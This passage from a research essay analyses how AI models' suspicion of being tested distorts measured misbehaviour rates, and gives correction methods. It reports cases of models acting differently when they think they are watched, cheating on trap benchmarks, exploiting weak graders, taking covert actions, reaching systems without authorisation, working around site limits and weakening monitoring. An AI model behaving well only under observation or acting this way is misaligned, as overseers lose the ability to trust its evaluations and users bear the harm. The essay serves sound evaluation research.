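The second result has a different weakness, which is that telling an agent a test measures whether it respects warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. Some of the improvement might therefore have occurred even if the agent had believed it was working for a real user. One could measure this by having the user ask the agent to heed any warnings it finds, with no mention of a test. If success rose just as much, the hint would be the cause, and the belief about being tested would matter little.

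Even so, the experiment shows why the share of runs in which a model suspects a test is a poor guide to bias. Two models could mention a test equally often but have their results biased in opposite directions, because one usually guesses the test's purpose correctly and the other doesn't.

### Experiments in which awareness improved behaviour

Earlier experiments mostly found that awareness made models behave better. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was in an alignment test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that awareness had produced part of the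 improvement. In its later work on metagaming, OpenAI cites o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as models whose awareness had already influenced alignment test results.

The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's activations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model often recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and then behaved unusually well. In about 13% of cases it called out the evaluator or refused to answer. Anthropic also found that internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

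The researchers then suppressed these representations with activation steering. In its simplest form, this means finding a direction **v** in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, and subtracting some of it while the model works:

**a**′ = **a** − c**v**,

where **a** is the original activations and c sets the strength of the change. If the model had behaved well because it recognised the scenario as fake, it should now behave worse. Its stated awareness fell sharply, and in some cases its rate of misaligned behaviour rose.

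The steered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of the improvement over them. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test might simply make its ethical principles more salient. That would still be a problem for measurement, because an ordinary user request might not have the same effect.

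Steering can also change more than the belief it targets. A representation of "suspicious content" might help a model detect fraudulent emails as well as artificial scenarios. Suppressing it could then cause misbehaviour by making the model worse at recognising harm, even if awareness of the test had no effect on its behaviour.

Anthropic partly checked this in a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, by steering with several directions related to test awareness and comparing them with random ones. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card passage reporting that suppressing one direction, "Testing vs. Conversation", moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage from steering is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the other awareness directions also had much smaller effects, so the result depends on which direction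 best captures the model's suspicion, and nobody knows that independently.

In the Fable 5.2 experiment described at the start, one added sentence sharply reduced cheating, whereas Hsu and Arnesen found that merely mentioning an evaluation had no significant effect. The added sentence described the benchmark as one that "measures agent behaviour", which is a strong hint about the objective in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The two findings are compatible if the model used this hint to work out what a good result would be.

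The effect also clearly depends on the model, since the same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's wider benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it did cheat on a TerminalBench 4.0 coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does and mainly differs in avoiding recognisable traps. One flawed task is weak evidence for this, but if it is right, Fable 5.2's low score is a poor guide to the kind of shortcut that real users are likely to encounter.

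Anthropic now tries to measure how often awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. For each transcript in its automated alignment tests, an investigator with interpretability tools looks for signs of this awareness in the activations. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher means that awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

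cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Hsu and Arnesen's results make this a serious omission, because the same awareness can improve one decision and spoil another. A judge also can't observe what the model would have done without the suspicion. Showing that would require a second run with the suspicion removed.

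### A correlation that disappeared within environments

Without such experiments, researchers can compare runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't. Apollo Research did this before the release of GPT-5 and initially found that the model took fewer covert actions when it showed awareness of being tested. The system card presented this as a sign that GPT-5 behaved well because it recognised the tests.

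Apollo Research withdrew that interpretation after improving the analysis. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* still found a negative correlation across the 3,110 pooled samples from all its test environments, but it was tiny (r = −0.051). Within most individual environments, there was no significant relationship.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model runs 1,000 times in each of two environments. In a coding task, it seldom suspects a test and often deceives. In a simulated audit, it often suspects a test and seldom deceives. Within each environment, suspicion makes no difference to how often the model deceives.

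| Environment | Deceptive runs when the model suspects a test | Deceptive runs when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task | 10 of 50 (20%) | 190 of 950 (20%) |
| Simulated audit | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Both together | 20 of 550 (3.6%) | 200 of 1,450 (13.8%) |

Suspicion has no effect on deception in either environment, but it appears to cut deception by about three-quarters when the two are pooled. The apparent drop arises because most of the suspicious runs come from the audit, where the model would have been honest anyway.

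One of Apollo's environments, an impossible coding task, originally contributed to a pattern like this. GPT-5 rarely mentioned an alignment test there, and Apollo counted 57% of runs as covert action. Under a stricter definition of deception, the figure fell to 2.1%, which weakened the overall correlation.

The result also depends on the kind of awareness measured. GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14.4% of all samples but only 7.2% of those with a covert action. By Bayes' rule, it took covert actions half as often as average when it showed this awareness. Apollo also measured a broader "grader awareness", which meant any reasoning about the purpose of the environment or what it rewarded. This appeared in 48.0% of all samples and 72.4% of those with a covert action, so GPT-5 took covert actions about 1.5 times as often as average when it showed grader awareness. Depending on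 which measure they looked at, someone could easily conclude that awareness makes GPT-5 more honest or less honest.

In one environment, which tested whether the model would secretly break a rule, even awareness of an alignment test correlated positively with breaking the rule (r = 0.271). Apollo noticed that GPT-5 reasoned much more deeply about the ethical conflict in the runs where it broke the rule. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to mention a test, so the awareness may not have caused the misconduct.

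Apollo's analysis doesn't rule out an effect of awareness. GPT-5's average rate of covert action was 2.46%, so an environment with 140 samples would typically contain only three or four cases, too few to detect a moderate effect. Apollo also judged awareness by what the model wrote, so unspoken suspicion in the runs counted as unaware would shrink the measured difference between the two groups. Apollo proposed changing the model's awareness directly in future work.

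A developer could easily make the same mistake with a deployment log. They might find that ChatGPT seldom misbehaves in turns where it mentions a test. But if most of those turns are riddles and exam questions, ChatGPT may have had little opportunity to misbehave, and the developer would learn nothing from the comparison about the effect of suspicion. Comparing only exam questions would be fairer, though even these vary in ways that could affect both suspicion and the answer.

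### When a model thinks nothing is at stake

A model that thinks it is being tested may also take more risks because it expects no real consequences. The essay *models may behave worse when eval aware* points out that an apparently unethical action is easier to justify inside a puzzle or a story, just as people don't usually object when an actor playing a thief steals on stage. A model might break into a computer because it thinks the task is a hacking puzzle, and this would be weak evidence that it would attack a company's real systems.

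A model may wrongly believe that it is in a test, which is dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real. It also found that Claude acted recklessly, meaning that it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

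These incidents illustrate how believing that nothing is at stake could make a model less restrained, but they are not cases of spontaneous suspicion, because Claude had good reason to expect a simulation. The test also instructed Claude to attack computers, and Claude ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. The evaluators apparently did no matching run in which they told Claude that the systems were real, so it is unknown how much of the behaviour depended on the false information.

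Claude's statements don't establish whether suspecting a test changes what it does, either. In the PyPI incident described earlier, Mythos 5 may have known that the internet was real and used its talk of a simulation as an excuse for continuing.

A later Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists unintended actions on live websites, including submitting a sensitive form and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. These actions are better evidence of persistence when blocked than of test suspicion, because an agent could do any of them while fully aware that the website was real. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

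### From constructed tests to logs

In logged conversations, a model that suspects a test usually has to guess from the user's message what the test measures. The student's chemistry question looks like a test of knowledge, which might make a suspicious model overconfident. If a user asks whether the model has run a program, the same model might suspect a test of honesty and answer more carefully. Suspicion would then make overconfidence look more common in the log and false claims about completed work less common. A developer who applied the same correction to every category of fault would make some rates more accurate and others less accurate.

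Suspicion could plausibly do real harm in Codex sessions that contain warnings. If an agent mistakes a colleague's warning for a prompt injection and deletes the files anyway, the log correctly records a failure that affected someone. The developer should keep it in the failure rate but would also want to know the cause, because the remedy may be to teach the model to tell a genuine warning from an attack. Training the model to be more cautious in general might not help, since the agent may already have thought it was being careful.

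The size of the effect in real use is much less certain than its existence in tests. All the interventions described here used constructed scenarios, most of them built to tempt the model into misbehaving. An ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, gives the model little opportunity to misbehave, whether or not it suspects a test. The interventions may also have created stronger beliefs than models form on their own. A model told directly that the task is a benchmark has little reason to doubt it, whereas one that briefly wonders about an odd file name may carry on as before. Williams and colleagues' monitors found suspicion influencing decisions less often in replayed chats than in alignment tests, which is consistent with a smaller effect in real use but doesn't show what the model would have done without the suspicion.

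Replaying real conversations could provide better evidence. A researcher could take conversations in which a model mentioned a test, suppress the suspicion with steering, and compare the new responses with unsteered ones from the same starting point. The task would stay the same, so the comparison would avoid the problem Apollo found. It would need random steering as a control, and many conversations to measure the rarer faults. Each fault would also need separate results, because the average across all of them could be close to zero even if suspicion made some faults much more common and others much less common.

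## How large the bias in a measured rate can be, and how to correct it

A rate read from a log can be exact for one purpose and several times too high for another, depending on what the developer wants it to measure.

### Three rates a developer might want

The all-traffic rate is the share of all turns in which the model misbehaves, including turns written by testers and turns where the model suspects a test. A company might use this rate to plan how many flagged answers its reviewers will have to handle. Testers can't bias it, because the rate includes their turns. Suspicion can't bias it either, since an answer that was good only because the model suspected a test was still a good answer. The remaining errors come from chance, grading and the choice of traffic. Williams and colleagues write that their ChatGPT figures best represent the "filtered slice" left after their exclusions, so those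 figures are close to an all-traffic rate for that slice.

The real-use rate is how often the model fails in turns where somebody needs the answer. Including testers' turns biases an estimate of this rate because nobody needs those answers. The model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't bias the estimate, because real users who prompt that suspicion, such as the student with the chemistry question, still rely on the answers.

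The unsuspecting rate is how often the model would misbehave in the same situations if it never suspected a test. A developer needs it to predict how the model will behave once the cues disappear, for instance when a kind of work that now looks like a test becomes routine. Unlike the other two rates, it is partly hypothetical, because it depends on what the model would have done without suspicion in the turns where it did suspect a test, and the log doesn't record that.

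### How far suspicion can move a rate

Consider only the turns in which a given fault could occur, and let *s* be the share of them in which the model suspects a test. Let r0 be the fault rate without suspicion and r1 the rate with it. In *n* such turns, the model misbehaves (1 − s) × n × r0 times without suspicion and s × n × r1 times with it. Adding these and dividing by *n* gives

measured rate = (1 − s) × r0 + s × r1.

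Subtracting r0 from both sides gives the bias:

measured rate − r0 = s × (r1 − r0).

The bias is therefore the share of turns in which the model suspects a test, multiplied by the effect of suspicion on the fault rate. This assumes that, without suspicion, those turns would have had the same fault rate as the others.

If suspicion suppresses the fault completely, *r1* is zero and the unsuspecting rate is the measured rate divided by (1 − *s*). With *s* at 5.38%, the share of ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.2 labelled as evaluations, the unsuspecting rate is 1.06 times the measured rate. With *s* at 23.5%, the highest share of real Codex cases in which any one model studied by Hsu and Arnesen mentioned a test, it is 1.31 times. Neither percentage is exactly *s*, because GPT-5.2 labelled the conversations afterwards and the Codex figure leaves out suspicion that the models didn't state.

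The table shows what a developer would multiply the measured rate by to get the rate when the model does not suspect a test. The effects of suspicion and the two larger shares are illustrative, though an 80% cut is close to the reduction in Fable 5.2's cheating from one added sentence.

| Share of relevant turns with suspicion | Suspicion prevents the fault | Suspicion cuts it by 80% | Suspicion doubles it |
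|---|---|---|---|
| 5.38% | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 23.5% | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 10.00 | 3.57 | 0.53 |

The last column matters because suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Naming the wrong objective lowered agents' success in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, so r1 can be higher than r0. If suspicion doubles the rate of a fault, the measured rate is at most twice the unsuspecting rate, but if suspicion prevents the fault, the measured rate can fall to almost zero while the unsuspecting rate stays high.

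At the shares measured so far, the correction is small compared with other errors. For example, Sheahan and Carroll report that replays of WildChat conversations predict production rates only to within a factor of about 3 on average. A developer working at that precision wouldn't notice a correction by a factor of 1.06, and a factor of 1.31 would rarely change a decision.

### Why the share must come from relevant situations

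The correction can be much larger if suspicion is concentrated where the fault can occur. Suppose a log has a million turns, and the model has an opportunity to cheat in 1,000 of them. It suspects a test in 1,000 turns, including 600 of those with an opportunity to cheat. It cheats in 10% of the opportunities where it doesn't suspect a test and in none where it does.

The log then contains 40 cases of cheating, or 4 per 100,000 turns. The relevant share of suspicion is 60%, so without suspicion there would have been 100 cases, or 10 per 100,000. This share should exclude the other 999,000 turns because they provide no evidence about cheating. A developer who used the overall share, 0.1%, would wrongly conclude that the rate without suspicion was also about 4 per 100,000.

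Among the published figures, the 23.5% is closer to the right kind of share, because Hsu and Arnesen selected cases in which an agent had to decide whether to respect a warning. It applies to that decision, not to other behaviour such as inventing facts.

Tests also seem to be more common among risky actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, then grouped similar calls into clusters. Most were low-risk. One of the riskiest clusters consisted of calls that built backdoors, disguised as ordinary features, to steal API keys. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts, and many of the other riskiest clusters, are evaluations, but it can't see enough of its customers' systems to be sure.

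About 0.8% of the million tool calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. If, for example, 2,000 of those were tests and no other calls were, tests would make up 0.2% of the traffic but a quarter of the irreversible calls, which matter most for safety.

### How far testers can move a rate

The same arithmetic works for testers. Let *t* be their share of turns, *v* the fault rate in those turns and *u* the rate for everyone else. Then

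measured rate = (1 − t) × u + t × v.

Here *t* is a share of all turns, because testers distort the rate by making the relevant situations more common.

Suppose testers send 5% of turns and provoke a fault in 1,000 of every 100,000 turns they send, while the rate for other users is 10 per 100,000. The measured rate is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 per 100,000 turns, about six times the rate for other users. Even if testers sent only 1% of turns, the measured rate would be 19.9, about twice the rate for other users.

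Suspicion in 5% of relevant turns could lower a rate by at most 5%, whereas testers with the same share raise it sixfold here. This is because suspicion can at most reduce the fault rate in those turns to zero, while the rate in testers' turns can easily be a hundred times as high as elsewhere. Testers have little effect on the measured rate of a common fault. If the rate were 1,000 per 100,000 for ordinary users and 2,000 for testers, a 5% share of testers would raise the measured rate only to 1,050.

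Survey researchers have a similar problem with teenagers who claim rare conditions as a joke. Jokers are a tiny share of all respondents, but they can be a large share of those who report having an artificial limb, because so few teenagers really have one.

### How a false trend can arise

The bias does the most damage when a developer compares models. Suppose that one model suspects a test in 5% of relevant turns and the next in 40%, that suspicion always prevents a certain fault, and that both models commit the fault in 20 per 100,000 relevant turns when they don't suspect a test. The measured rate falls from 19 to 12 per 100,000. In samples of 700,000 turns, this would be a fall from 133 cases to 84, far more than chance would normally produce. The developer would report an improvement of more than a third, although the new model is just as likely to misbehave when it doesn't suspect a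 test.

Testers can also create a false trend. In the example with 5% testers, suppose the old model recognised half of the testers' attempts, the new model recognises all of them, and neither misbehaves when it recognises one. The measured rate would fall from 34.5 to 9.5 per 100,000, even though the rate for other users stayed at 10 per 100,000.

There is some evidence that suspicion rises from one release to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. According to cheema, test awareness also shaped a choice in more of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 than for three earlier models. But these figures come from tests, so they don't show that suspicion has risen by a similar amount in real use.

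The experiment by peralice shows how a real improvement can look larger than it is. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the sentence about a benchmark (57% against 34%) and 7.6 times as often with it (53% against 7%). If 40% of the relevant turns in a log contained such a cue, the rates would be 55.4% and 23.2%, and Fable 5.1 would appear to cheat 2.4 times as often. Even the comparison without the sentence may exaggerate the improvement, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised the trap without the cue.

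In ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues measured hateful content at 11.4 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. For suspicion alone to explain the fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, it would have had to rise from 0% to 53% of the relevant turns and prevent hateful content in all of them. This seems unlikely for ordinary chat.

A change in testers could explain such movements more easily. If testers provoked hateful content at a rate of 1,000 per 100,000, an increase of about two percentage points in their share of turns would raise the overall rate from 17.8 to 39.0. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a developer would need to rule it out before attributing the rise to the model.

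### Why more data from the same log does not help

A larger sample reduces chance error but not these biases. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for scores that average over test-like and ordinary contexts. In their example, one model always shows a behaviour in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. If half of the contexts are test-like, both models score 50%, although only the first changes its behaviour with the context.

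The same is true of a log. Suppose the measured rate is 12 per 100,000 and the developer knows the model is suspicious in 40% of relevant turns. The rate could be 20 without suspicion and zero with it, 12 in both cases, or zero without suspicion and 30 with it. To tell which is true, the developer needs information about r0 or r1 separately. The remedies below differ mainly in where that information comes from.

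### Excluding accounts, channels or known prompts

The simplest way to correct for testers is to exclude the accounts and channels where they are common. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded employees and API traffic. This kind of exclusion doesn't depend on what the model did, so it can't selectively remove misbehaviour within an account.

Excluding the busiest accounts as probable scripts can, however, remove most of the traffic. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines three one-hour samples from a public platform that runs AI models. Between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts made at least ten requests in each hour, but the ten largest accounts supplied 77% to 87% of the requests. Those ten were mainly platform accounts, which may pass on requests from thousands of people who need answers.

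Rates may also differ widely within the remaining traffic. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for cases in which coding agents weakened monitoring or review without permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the public SWE-chat collection, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. The combined rate is about 1.1%. Excluding the Transluce sessions would raise it to 1.9%, and excluding the SWE-chat sessions would lower it to almost zero. This difference does not depend on testers, since both groups had work to do.

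A less drastic option is to count no more than, say, 100 turns from any account. This keeps a single script from dominating the rate but still includes every user. It also moves the estimate from the average turn towards the average account, so a large business with a serious problem would count for less.

Matching prompts against published benchmarks and known jailbreaks is more precise. Developers already search training data for benchmark questions and could run the same search on a log. An exact match is good evidence of where the text came from, but not of why somebody sent it. The search would flag the student's question if her teacher had taken it from a public exam, and would miss a riddle a tester had reworded.

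Removing matches can also raise or lower a rate. If 2% of turns were benchmark questions that never led to the fault, deleting them would raise a rate of 10 per 100,000 to 10.2. Deleting the seven jailbreak prompts from WildChat would lower its rate of toxic responses by about 2.5%. Both changes are small, and neither addresses suspicion among the users who remain.

### Dropping the turns that the model suspects

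Deleting every turn in which the model suspected a test can make a developer's estimate of the unsuspecting rate worse. Auditors already select transcripts in a similar way for case studies, which is sensible because it removes the most obvious reason to dismiss the behaviour as a response to a test. In an article on auditing models for misbehaviour, Anthropic took its main case studies from runs in which the model didn't state that it was in an evaluation, but warned that this selection is far from enough.

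In this illustration, an agent works through 100,000 turns and meets a warning in 100 of them. Ignoring the warning is the fault.

| | Turns | Turns with a warning | Warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model suspects nothing | 99,000 | 40 | 8 |
| The model suspects a test | 1,000 | 60 | 6 |
| All turns | 100,000 | 100 | 14 |

The model ignores 20% of warnings when it suspects nothing and 10% when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, it would ignore 20 of the 100 warnings, so the unsuspecting rate is 20 per 100,000 turns. The measured rate is 14 per 100,000. If the developer drops the 1,000 turns in which the model suspected a test, 8 ignored warnings remain in 99,000 turns. That is 8.1 per 100,000, which is further from 20 than the measured rate.

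The deletion removed only 1% of the turns but 60% of the warnings. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 8 faults by the 40 remaining warnings, which gives 20%, and applying that rate to all 100 warnings.

The repaired estimate is right only if the 60 deleted warnings resembled the 40 that remained. This is doubtful because the strongest temptations probably look most like tests. If the model would have ignored 40% of the 60 suspicious-looking warnings had it thought they were genuine, the true unsuspecting rate would be 8 + 24 = 32 per 100,000, and the repaired estimate would still be too low.

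Deletion also leaves in the log any turns where the model suspected a test but didn't say so. If the model whose rate fell from 19 to 12 as its suspicion rose to 40% wrote about only a quarter of its suspicions, the developer could remove only 10% of the relevant turns. The rate in the rest would be 13.3, still far below 20.

The real-use rate should include turns where the model suspected a test, if the users in those turns needed help. In the table, the model ignored six warnings while suspecting a test. Heeding them might have protected six people's files.

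### Reweighting the log

Instead of deleting turns, a developer can give them different weights. The method is common in surveys. If a sample has too many young people, the analyst counts each young person's answers for less. For a log, the developer would sort turns into types of situation and estimate how common each type is among people who need the answer. The real-use estimate is then the sum, over all types, of

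share of the type in real use × fault rate within the type.

For example, users might ask about work supposedly running in the background in 100 of every 100,000 turns, and the model might lie in 8% of those 100. The measured rate of lying would then be 8 per 100,000 turns. If a survey of users indicated that half of those questions came from testers, the developer would halve the weight given to this type of question and get a rate of about 4 per 100,000.

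This works well when testers write just as real customers would, and less well when their messages differ from other users' within a type, for instance because testers press harder for a lie. The weights also depend on the survey, and an error in the weights causes an error in the estimate. If testers actually asked only a quarter of the questions, the right answer would be 6.

Unequal weights also increase chance error. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size,

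(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose 990 turns have a weight of 1 and ten turns of a rare type have a weight of 50. The effective sample size is about 85, so the 1,000 turns give roughly as precise an estimate as 85 equally weighted ones. A grading error in one of the ten rare turns would count 50 times as much as an error in one of the other 990.

Williams and colleagues suggest a related technique for failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, such as those that occur once in 10 million conversations. A developer would oversample conversations likely to cause the failure, then use weights to correct for the oversampling. The developer knows how much to correct because it chose the sampling probabilities, whereas it doesn't know how testers chose what to ask.

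Reweighting by type of situation does nothing for the unsuspecting rate if the model's suspicion changes its behaviour within each type.

### Reporting rates by level of suspicion

A developer can also publish several rates instead of one, such as one each for turns with no signs, some signs and clear signs of suspicion. This discards no data and gives readers some idea of whether the model behaves better or worse when it shows suspicion. The ideal result would be evaluation invariance, Cheema's term for a model behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated.

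The differences between the levels are correlations, so they can mislead in the way that Apollo's pooled GPT-5 results did. Comparing turns within one type of situation reduces this error but leaves few cases in each group. For example, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to be working in the background in about 58 sampled turns. If 1% of the relevant turns showed clear suspicion, and suspicion had no effect, we would expect fewer than one of these false claims to occur in a suspicious turn. We could therefore learn almost nothing about the effect from finding none.

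A single scale of suspicion can also combine beliefs that have different effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines Qwen3-32B's reasoning about prompts from FORTRESS, a safety dataset. The model sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a test of ability than when it described a test of boundaries. The gap appeared in every condition the researchers tried, including those in which they altered the model's activations.

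Suppose a model complies with 60% of harmful requests when it suspects a test of ability and 25% when it suspects a test of safety. In a log where 80% of the suspected tests are of ability, the model would comply in 53% of the turns where it suspects a test. In a log where only 20% are, it would comply in 32%. A developer who recorded only whether the model suspected a test would see very different rates in the two logs and might conclude that the model had changed. Recording what the model thinks the test is for would prevent this mistake, as long as the model states it.

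### Replaying a conversation with the cue removed

The most direct way to estimate the effect of suspicion is to change the cue and keep everything else the same. A developer could take a logged request for a file named solution.py, change the name to something ordinary, and have the model answer both versions many times. The difference between the two fault rates estimates the effect of the cue in that conversation. peralice's experiment added a cue instead of removing one.

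With pairs like these, the developer no longer has to assume that suspected and unsuspected turns are otherwise alike. The developer can also concentrate on situations where the fault can occur, because in a random sample a fault with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would hardly ever appear in either version.

To measure the effect of the cues, a developer must compare replays without them to replays of the unchanged conversations, never to the logged answers. Suppose the developer selects 100 conversations because the model misbehaved in them, and that on average the model would misbehave in 10% of fresh attempts at the same conversations. Replaying them unchanged would produce about ten faults, so seeing ten faults after removing the cues would not show that suspicion had caused the other 90. Comparing two sets of replays also cancels much of the error from an imperfect replay environment, because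 both versions run in the same one.

Some cues are part of the task. Removing the four lettered options from the student's chemistry question would turn it into an open question, which may be harder, so any change in the fault rate could come from the added difficulty. The model may also remain suspicious because of a cue the developer didn't notice, in which case the replays would underestimate the effect of suspicion. The developer could detect this by measuring suspicion in both versions, at least when the model states its suspicion or the suspicion shows up in the activations.

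For agents, inconsistencies in the replay's simulated tool responses can add new cues that suggest a test. If an odd response has already made the agent suspicious, changing a file name may make no difference.

Replays can also help with false trends. OpenAI suggests comparing models on a fixed set of production conversations, which keeps the share of testers and the difficulty of their messages constant. Sheahan and Carroll did something similar with public data, giving 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and having GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of these models were also ranked using Petri, a tool that creates artificial conversations to test models, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

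The real and artificial prompts produced nearly the same ranking of models. This is reassuring, because the rankings would probably differ more if test cues affected some models much more than others. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may mainly measure general quality, and a ranking can stay the same while every rate is wrong. Reusing a fixed set of conversations also can't keep suspicion constant, because a newer model may recognise cues that its predecessor missed.

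### Giving bounds

When a developer can't measure the effect of suspicion, it can still state how wrong the rate could be. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived bounds for contaminated survey samples in the 1990s, and the same reasoning works here. Suppose that the model suspects a test in at most a share *L* of relevant situations. If all the suspected turns were free of faults, the unsuspecting rate would be

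measured rate / (1 − L).

If the model misbehaved in every suspected turn, it would be

(measured rate − L) / (1 − L),

or zero if that is negative. The measured rate in these formulas is a proportion of the relevant situations, not of all turns.

Suppose that agents ignore 20% of the warnings in a log. If they suspect a test in at most 4.6% of all the warnings, the lowest share of stated suspicion among Hsu and Arnesen's six models, then they ignore between 16.1% and 21.0% of warnings when they don't suspect a test. With the highest share, 23.5%, the range is 0% to 26.1%. Both ranges would be wider if the models also had suspicions that they didn't state.

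These bounds become uninformative for a rare fault, because even a few turns in which the model suspects a test could contain every case. If experiments show that suspicion makes a fault less common, the measured rate is a lower bound on the rate when the model does not suspect a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues use this reasoning to judge which claims a test can support. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and a developer claims that the rate in deployment is below 10%. If being tested lowers scheming by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false.

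A developer can also work out how much suspicion would make its claim false. Suppose it measures a fault rate of 12 per 100,000 and wants to claim that the rate is below 15 per 100,000 when the model doesn't suspect a test. If suspicion prevents the fault completely, the claim holds as long as the model is suspicious in less than 1 − 12/15, or 20%, of relevant situations. Readers can then compare that threshold with the available evidence on how often the model is suspicious.

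The developer can bound the bias from testers much more tightly than these general bounds do by examining the cases. The GPT-5.4 sample has only about 58 false claims about background work, few enough to check individually where privacy rules allow it. Suppose that 20 are tests, 25 come from people who needed the answer, and 13 are unclear. The real-use rate is then between 25 and 38 cases in 700,000 turns, or 3.6 to 5.4 per 100,000. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how many testers are in the rest of the log, although removing the testers' other turns from the total would raise both figures slightly.

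The same check can't recover the unsuspecting rate. Testers add cases of misbehaviour that someone can read and classify, but when suspicion prevents a fault, the model gives an ordinary good answer that looks like hundreds of thousands of others. To find those missing cases, a developer has to replay the situations where the fault could have occurred, with the cue removed. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no ordinary version to compare with. They recommend leaving the effect undetermined for those tasks.
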